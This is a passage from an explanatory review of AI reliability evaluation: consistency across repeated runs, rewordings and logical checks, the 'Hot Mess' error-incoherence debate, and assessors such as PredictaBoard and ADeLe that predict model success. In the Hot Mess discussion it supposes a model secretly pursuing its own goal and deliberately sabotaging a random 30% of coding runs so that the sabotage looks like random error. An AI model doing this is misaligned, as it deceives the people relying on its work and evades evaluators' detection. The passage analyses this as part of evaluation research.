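Using only five runs also inflates the score. A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. The ICML formula exceeds the true value by $4p(1-p)/K$ on average, which for this task is 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with 20. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

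The last column of the table avoids this bias. Its score is twice the share of pairs of runs with the same outcome, minus 1. With three successes in five runs, four of the ten pairs agree, so the score is −0.20. Negative scores have to stay in the average, even though they look odd for a single task, because they offset the cases in which an unpredictable task happens to give the same result five times.

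### Variation in actions and cost

Two successful runs can still differ in what the agent did. Suppose an agent handling an order looks it up, checks stock, charges the card and sends a confirmation. On the next run it charges the card before checking stock. Both runs succeed, but if something had interrupted the second one between those two steps, the customer might have paid for an item that was not available.

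Rabanser and colleagues measure such differences in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each action type in two runs and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The distance between two runs is 0 when each action type makes up the same share of both runs, and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. Consistency is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs. Two runs with the same four actions in different orders therefore score 1.

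The second measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a value from 0 to 1. If two four-step sequences differ only by a swap of two neighbouring steps, it takes two edits to turn one into the other, so their distance is 2/4 and their consistency is 0.5.

Agents scored much higher on the mix of actions than on their order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. Some gap was inevitable under the preprint's formulas, because a pair of runs can never score lower on the mix than on the order. Princeton University's page calculates the mix score differently, taking the square root of the divergence first. If one run has two searches and two reads, and another has two searches and two edits, their consistency is 0.50 by the preprint's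 formula and 0.29 with the square root. The page also compares only successful runs, so a task with fewer than two successes contributes nothing.

For cost, the researchers use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They average it over several resources, such as money, time and number of actions, and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1:

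$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp(-\text{average CV})$$

Suppose five runs cost $1, $1, $1, $1 and $6. The mean is $2, and the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared difference from the mean) is also $2. The CV is therefore 1, and a score based only on cost would be 0.37.

This measure works poorly for quantities that are usually zero. Princeton University's list of six resources includes the number of errors. An agent that makes a single error across five otherwise identical runs has a CV of 2 for errors, twice the CV for the sixfold jump in cost, and its overall score drops to 0.72. The score also depends on whether failed runs count. The page includes them, while the ICML paper describes the measure as restricted to successes. An agent that gives up early when it fails would look more erratic if failed runs were included.

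### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated runs to ask what kind of errors models make. Their work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, splits error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

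Suppose the right answer to a question is A. In ten runs, one model answers A four times and B six times. Another also answers A four times but splits its errors evenly among B, C and D. Both are wrong 60% of the time. If error-incoherence is calculated from squared error, with the chosen option coded as 1 and the rest as 0, it is 0.4 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic version for their main results on multiple-choice questions, but they found the same patterns with squared error.

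Error-incoherence has a simpler meaning for coding tasks. If a program passes a given test with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same.

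The effect of model size, by contrast, depended on the difficulty of the question. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but remained as incoherent or became slightly more so on the hardest. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged, but an agent can't average irreversible actions.

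Hägele and colleagues suggest, based on this, that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objects to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that error-incoherence fell or stayed level as models grew in most of the experiments, and that error-incoherence is a share of error and doesn't measure how large the error is. A model that almost never errs could have very high error-incoherence and still be dangerously capable.

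In the discussion below RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had been careless, and they revised the post. They stood by the paper, arguing that companies try to reduce total error regardless of its type, so it is worth predicting which type will remain. They also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, but this is true only if the model acts on that goal consistently. For example, a model that deliberately sabotaged a random 30% of otherwise successful coding runs would have an error-incoherence of 0.7.

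*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the finding about length. Long chains of reasoning may justify more of the answer options than short ones can, whichever model writes them. If so, the comparison within each question would reflect the questions much more than the models. The correlation would still help someone decide which answers to check. On the multiple-choice tests, however, part of the variance may come from the prompts rather than from repetition, because each sample's prompt had a different random set of worked examples.

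### When variation is harmless or useful

Variation in wording often does no harm. The Thinking Machines completions, for example, first diverged over two correct ways of naming Feynman's birthplace.

Some tasks call for varied output. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They add that an agent able to reach its goal by several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that follows a fixed plan. They therefore advise leaving out the action measures where flexibility matters more than easy auditing.

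Variation also helps when someone can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes, so the relevant figures are pass@8 and the cost of eight runs. When an agent issues refunds without review, every run takes effect, so pass^k is the better measure.

Even without a checker, a majority vote can remove errors that vary between runs. If System B's errors were independent, taking the majority of three runs would reduce its error rate from 20% to about 10%. Voting would not reduce System A's error rate, because it repeats the same errors every time.

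## Consistency across rewordings and related questions

Users rarely ask a question in the same words, so a model that answers a repeated input consistently may still give different answers when the wording changes. For example, one employee might ask whether the company refunds taxi fares, and another might ask whether taxis count as travel expenses. Evaluators measure this variation by rewording questions and checking whether the answers stay the same. They can also ask logically related questions, whose answers may differ but should not contradict each other.

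### Writing and checking the rewordings

The evaluator writes several versions of each question, discards any that change the correct answer, runs the model on the rest and compares its answers. Language models now do much of this work. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one model to reword questions, a second to judge whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer, and a third to mark the tested model's answers. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" passes the second model's check, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" does not.

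A faulty rewording can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In one question from Thakur and colleagues, the model must find the total thickness of four books and is told that the third is 5 mm thinner than the second. A reworded version breaks the problem into smaller questions, including how much thinner the third book is. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original but said the reworded version didn't give enough information. The researchers count that as a failure, but Phi-4 was right unless the new version still states the 5 mm difference somewhere. They acknowledge that no human checked the second model's decisions.

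In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had three human experts examine samples of the changes most likely to damage a question, such as typos and deleted words, and had a language model examine samples of every kind of change. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

### Spread, ratio and agreement

The simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst. It tends to grow as the evaluator tries more wordings, and chance contributes to it. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. Across ten wordings, its best and worst accuracy will typically differ by about 14 percentage points, even though no wording is better than another.

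Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded inputs}}{\text{accuracy on original inputs}},\ 1\right)$$

This ratio can be perfect even when many answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right under each of two wordings:

| | Right under wording 2 | Wrong under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under wording 1 | 55 | 15 |
| Wrong under wording 1 | 15 | 15 |

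The ratio is 1 and the spread is 0, but the answers to 30 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of being right, about 42 would have changed.

*Brittlebench* measures this instability with a brittleness score, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from rewording the same question. In the example, the 30 changed questions each have a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the average variance within questions is 0.075. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the brittleness is 0.075 / 0.21, or about 0.36. The brittleness score equals 1 minus the rescaled consistency score from the previous section, with wordings in place of runs.

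Item-by-item agreement compares the answers themselves, so it also detects a change from one wrong answer to another. For each question, the score is the share of all pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. If four wordings produce "Paris" three times and "Lyon" once, three of the six pairs agree, so the score is 0.5. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) extends this to free text by giving each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It also proposes a statistical test of whether a system is perfectly consistent, which seems unnecessary, since one genuine disagreement shows that it isn't.

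*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) shows that accuracy can fall much less than agreement. One kind of change to the prompt altered about 19.5% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Accuracy fell by only 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, because some answers went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

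### ParaRel and the first formatting tests

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. The model fills in the blank in 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both produce the same television network. BERT-large, a 2018 model that predicts missing words, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of rewordings. It completed 48.1% of the facts correctly with the standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly with every wording. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) found that similar models became both more accurate and more consistent when trained on more text.

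*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. In about 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout.

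### How much comes from crude marking

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by which permitted answer it gave the highest probability. They also tried checking whether the output began with the expected text. Both methods can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods like these.

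Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. With probability-based scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. With this change in scoring, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

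Some marking rules are cruder than others. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as when a language model judged the answers. But on a reading test, a word-matching rule gave "Fifty years" only half marks because the answer key had "50 years".

The argument holds for average accuracy, but many individual answers in Hua and colleagues' own data still changed. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 14%, even though overall accuracy hardly moved. Hua and colleagues cite these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness,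 but that conclusion is too strong for someone who needs the answer to a particular question.

The 27% includes questions where just one of the 12 answers differed. For MATH, the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the template. Hua and colleagues varied only the text around each question, so their results can't show how models respond when the question itself changes.

Using a language model as judge can also introduce instability. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions could change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it was judging. The verdicts varied more than those of human annotators. Verdicts combined from several versions of the instructions were substantially more stable. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which probably makes the task easier, and it agreed closely with the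 students on most benchmarks.

### Later measurements

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions themselves. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. Across these versions, models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used token probabilities to determine each model's answer, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, but they kept the instructions and answer format the same, so a mismatch in format is a less likely explanation for the changes in answers.

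Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions in training, though the evidence is weak. The drop was somewhat more common on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was not significant.

*Brittlebench* includes two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning). For each kind of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original to the worst variant of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

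| | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing hurt every model's performance, but paraphrasing had little effect on most models' accuracy. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Real users' rewordings could therefore reduce accuracy more.

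Differences between wordings accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because each version ran only once and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same wording. A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But Lunardi and colleagues found rankings nearly unchanged, with correlations above 0.9. Their models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, so most gaps were probably too large for rewording to change the models' order.

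Thakur and colleagues, who tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, report the most dramatic figures. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original questions. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. These last two figures resemble pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of runs, so the gap between them widens as the evaluator adds wordings. A model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each of 14 wordings would also solve all 14 for only 38% of the questions.

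Across all the models and benchmarks, breaking a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of originally correct answers wrong, while adding blank space made 11.7% wrong. Some of the 11.7% may be ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature zero, the setting Thakur and colleagues used.

They also report that strong models lose more correct answers to rewording than they gain, while some weak models gain more than they lose. This is largely because a model that starts at 93.4% correct can gain at most 6.6 points. Confidence partly predicted which correct answers would change. Rewording overturned 38.1% of those with low token probabilities and 18.5% of those with high ones.

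An evaluator with a small budget should still test several rewordings of each question. In this study, testing one rewording per question found only 30% of the questions whose outcome changed under the full set of rewordings, while testing five found 74% and testing ten found 93%.

### Logical checks without an answer key

If a model gives a 50% chance that Argentina will win the World Cup, it should give at least a 50% chance that Argentina will survive the group stage. An evaluator can check this before the tournament begins. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose such checks for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. They choose questions whose true answers must satisfy some rule, then see whether the model's answers satisfy it. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

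The tests measured whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed four rules for forecasts. Each violation is scored from 0 to 1, and the table gives the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Check | What the forecasts should satisfy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same forecast for every wording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
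| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high figures for Bayes' rule partly reflect a stricter standard. For negation, the size of a violation is the gap between the two sides of the equation. For Bayes' rule it is the square root of that gap, so a gap of 0.04 is enough for a violation of 0.2.

Fluri and colleagues asked the models the same question four times to see how much of the inconsistency was random. Randomness explained less than 20% of the large violations in the paraphrase check.

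The approach also works outside forecasting. When GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 defendants, it refused bail to 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. In rare cases, Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image, so at least one evaluation in each of those pairs was badly wrong.

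### Betting against a forecaster

Violations of different logical rules are hard to compare or add up. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them on one scale by measuring each as the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. Each probability is the price in dollars at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.10 whatever happens. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

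With fixed prices, the trader could repeat this without limit, so any inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which prices move as the trader bets. Moving a statement's price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns the trader $\ln p_1 - \ln p_0$ if the statement is true and $\ln(1-p_1) - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it is false. Their measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee in every possible outcome. If $f$ is the forecast for an event and $g$ the forecast for its negation, the trader does best by moving the prices to a consistent pair that earns the same profit either way. That profit is

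$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\right)$$

For 0.6 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and gains about 0.01. The gain is much less than 0.10 because the prices move against the trader during the trade. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01.

The measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 that an event will happen and 0.01 that it won't add up to 0.90, so they miss 1 by the same 0.10 as before, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts that chance at 1%.

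Paleka and colleagues apply the measure to ten rules. One, the conditional check, requires the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ to equal the probability of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction websites and 52% of questions based on news articles.

Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. For the conditional check, the correlation between violations and Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check predicted Brier scores poorly, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on a general knowledge test. Much of the relationship may therefore exist because more capable models are better at both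 staying consistent and forecasting accurately.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can pass every rewording test by giving the same wrong answer each time. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the subject of each sentence and always gave the most common answer for that kind of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, so ranking by consistency alone would have put it above every language model they tested.

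Something similar may explain a puzzling result from Lunardi and colleagues. Among their larger models, consistency rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.79), but among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51). Four of the small models had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, to two decimal places, and all their scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models that chose the same option number for every question would get these scores, and no paraphrase could change their answers.

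Logical checks have the same limit. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster whose beliefs are coherent but mistaken could pass all ten checks.

Improving consistency doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, or even consistency on other checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that the trader would choose. The new forecasts followed the rules used to adjust them more closely, but they didn't reliably follow other rules better or predict outcomes more accurately. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass such checks could also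 become more consistent without becoming a better forecaster.

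## Predicting success before the model answers

Repeating or rewording a question can expose an unreliable answer, but it requires running the model several times. If a user could predict from the question alone that the model would probably fail, they could send the question to a person or another model instead. Researchers have tried making these predictions with separate programs, people and the models themselves.

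### How an assessor learns

To build an assessor, a developer runs the model on thousands of items and marks each output right or wrong. The developer then describes every item by a list of numbers, its features, and trains a classifier to predict success from them. One simple classifier, logistic regression, gives each feature $x_j$ a weight $w_j$ and computes the chance of success as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_mx_m)}}$$

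Training finds the weights and the constant $b$ that best fit the record of past results.

Suppose the expense office uses a single feature, which is 1 for a foreign-currency claim and 0 for a domestic one. Training the assessor on a system that usually fails on foreign claims might give $b = 2$ and a weight of −4. The assessor would then predict an 88% chance of success on a domestic claim and 12% on a foreign one. With System B, whose errors follow no pattern, the weight would be near zero and the prediction would be about 80% for every claim, so it wouldn't help the office choose which claims to check.

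Many assessors take their features from an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. With an embedding, nobody has to guess beforehand that a feature such as currency matters. But a person can't read those numbers, so it is hard to find out why an item got a low prediction.

The developer has to test the assessor on items left out of training. Leaving out random items from a benchmark makes for an easier test, because similar items remain in the training data. Leaving out whole benchmarks is closer to real use, where people's requests may be unlike anything in the training data.

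Every model needs its own record of successes and failures, which is expensive to collect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite two ways to cut the cost. A single assessor that shares information across many models needs fewer results from each new one, and a small language model can sometimes predict the failures of a larger one. On certain tasks, rejecting the items that the larger model was predicted to fail almost halved both errors and computing costs.

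### PredictaBoard and the predictably valid region

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to compare assessors on equal terms. They took the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. For each model they trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of embedding and three classifiers, which made 492 pairs of model and assessor. An assessor may use the question and the model's internal activations while the model reads it, but not the model's answer. This avoids spending computation on answers that will be wrong, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor.

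Most of these assessors performed close to chance. Only a few were noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15, where a perfect forecast scores 1. No embedding consistently beat the others, even though one came from OpenAI and another used only short sequences in the text.

Better assessors could close only part of the gap. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on any run, the best possible forecast is 70%, and nobody can tell from the question which runs will fail.

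The main measure in PredictaBoard is the predictably valid region. This is the largest share of items that a user can accept, starting with the most promising, while keeping the error rate below a chosen tolerance. Suppose an assessor ranks ten items from most to least promising, and the model answers all of them correctly except the fifth, eighth and ninth. Accepting the first seven gives one error in seven, or 14%, and accepting the first eight gives two in eight, or 25%. With a tolerance of 20%, the region is 70% of the items. With a tolerance of 10%, it is 40%, because accepting the fifth item raises the error rate to 20%. Each region is one point on the accuracy-rejection curve described earlier.

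The measure scores the model and the assessor together because scoring either one alone can mislead. A model that fails every item is perfectly predictable, so its assessor would rank first if assessors were scored alone, even though the predictably valid region is zero. In an illustration by Pacchiardi and colleagues, one model is right on 66% of items and another on 50%, but the forecasts for the second are much better (a Brier score of 0.029 against 0.132). The second model and its assessor score higher together when the tolerance is 10% or less.

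In the actual results, the best pairs had large regions at a required accuracy of 80%. The regions were much smaller at 90%, and above 95% they were close to zero for every assessor. The table shows why with a rough calculation for a model that is right on 75% of the questions, as the most accurate model was. It gives the share of items a user could accept from such a model if the assessor has an AUROC of 0.7 and its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

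| Required accuracy | Assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 | Perfect assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 94% |
| 90% | 24% | 83% |
| 95% | 3% | 79% |

Raising accuracy from 75% to 80% requires only a small improvement, so even a weak assessor can reject enough of the failures. At 95%, no more than one in 20 accepted items can be wrong, and a weak assessor can identify very few items that are likely enough to be correct.

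The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so a user should compare them at the error rate that matters for the job. The region may still be a little optimistic, because the cut-off is chosen with the outcomes already known, while a user has to choose it beforehand. When Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, the regions were smaller and different pairs ranked highest.

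### ADeLe: rating what an item demands

An assessor might transfer better to new benchmarks if its features described what makes an item hard instead of what its text looks like. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which is based on this idea.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating an item from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A classic psychology puzzle, for example, asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative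 reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could solve an item at level 4, though Zhou and colleagues have not checked the levels against people's actual success rates.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item, and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the settled human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement among the human raters before the discussion averaged 0.83.

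The next step is to run a model on all the items and estimate its ability on each scale. For a given scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are more likely to come from the demand in question. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rate at each level. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-\theta)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand, $k$ sets how steeply success falls, and $\theta$ is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. If $k$ were 1, it would have a 91% chance of success at level 2 and a 33% chance at level 5.

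Unlike accuracy, ability shouldn't depend on how many hard items a test contains. Llama's accuracy on the items used for this estimate was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower that accuracy to below 40%, but wouldn't change the success rate at each level, and therefore wouldn't change the ability.

Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% of GSM8K right, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand only 2 and 1. It got 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where the demands reach 4 and 5. Although GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, the model did slightly worse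 on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge.

The ability profile allows only rough forecasts. To estimate the probability of success on each item, Zhou and colleagues train a separate assessor for each model. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 demand ratings and a score for how hard the answer is to guess, which is lower for multiple-choice questions. Training takes about four seconds per model, not counting the time spent rating the items.

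They compared it with two other predictors that work from the text. One was a random forest using GloVe word embeddings from 2014, averaged over the question. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, which took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models tested, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The scores of these two predictors on new benchmarks come from the preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

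| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings gave no better ranking than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they gave a better one on unfamiliar tasks. They were also better calibrated throughout. On new benchmarks their ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned model and 0.11 for the word embeddings. According to the preprint, an assessor with only six of the scales did about as well.

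### How much of the ADeLe result carries over

The assessor's score on familiar tasks overstates how useful it would be to someone with a single kind of question, because an assessor can score well simply by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. GPT-4o was right on 27% of the items in ChemLLMBench, a chemistry test, and on 99% of those in a test of date arithmetic. Based on the item counts on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a predictor that knew only which benchmark each item came from and GPT-4o's accuracy on that benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.81. The demand-based assessor reached 0.88 for GPT-4o, so the ratings added something, but much less than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests.

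This probably also explains much of the difference from PredictaBoard, where the best assessors only came near 0.7. All its test questions came from one benchmark, so the assessors had no easy benchmarks to tell from hard ones.

On new benchmarks, the demand ratings had the largest advantage for conventional chat models. For GPT-4o, their AUROC was 0.83, against 0.74 for the fine-tuned alternative. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the AUROCs were nearly the same, at 0.710 and 0.704, and the largest of the distilled DeepSeek models gave a similar result. The ratings were still better calibrated for o1, with an ECE of 0.015 against 0.095. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower AUROCs partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models and partly to training data that did not cover all combinations of demands.

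Filtering the items may have helped every assessor. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items and removed about a quarter because they looked ambiguous, they seemed to have wrong answer keys, or two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. This filtering makes sense for measuring ability, but real users also ask ambiguous questions.

The tests also used old models: six from OpenAI (from Babbage, which got 10% of the items right, to o1, which got 84%), five versions of Llama 3, and four distilled DeepSeek models. The project's website still presents version 1.0, with the profiles of those 15. Some of their estimated abilities were already above 5, the top of the rubrics, where the curve is an extrapolation. Today's models would presumably exceed the top of more scales, so applying the method to them would first require harder items and higher levels. Zhou and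 colleagues designed the scales to be extended without changing the ratings of older items. It is unclear whether the forecasts would be as good for models that reason at length, and the results for o1 give some reason for doubt.

### Forecasts by people

Most people who use a language model have no assessor, so they try the model on a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues studied this judgement in 2024 and called it the human generalization function. In their notation, $b(x \mid x', f)$ is a person's belief, after seeing model $f$'s answer to question $x'$, that the model will answer another question $x$ correctly.

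The function matters because people's beliefs determine which questions they give to the model. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of a user's questions that are question $x$, and $t(x)$ is 1 when the model gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, the success rate in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x)$$

Here the mix of questions depends on the model, whereas a benchmark fixes it in advance. As the earlier example of the two mathematics models showed, the better model can then have the higher error rate. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof places no limits on how people choose their questions, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one occurs.

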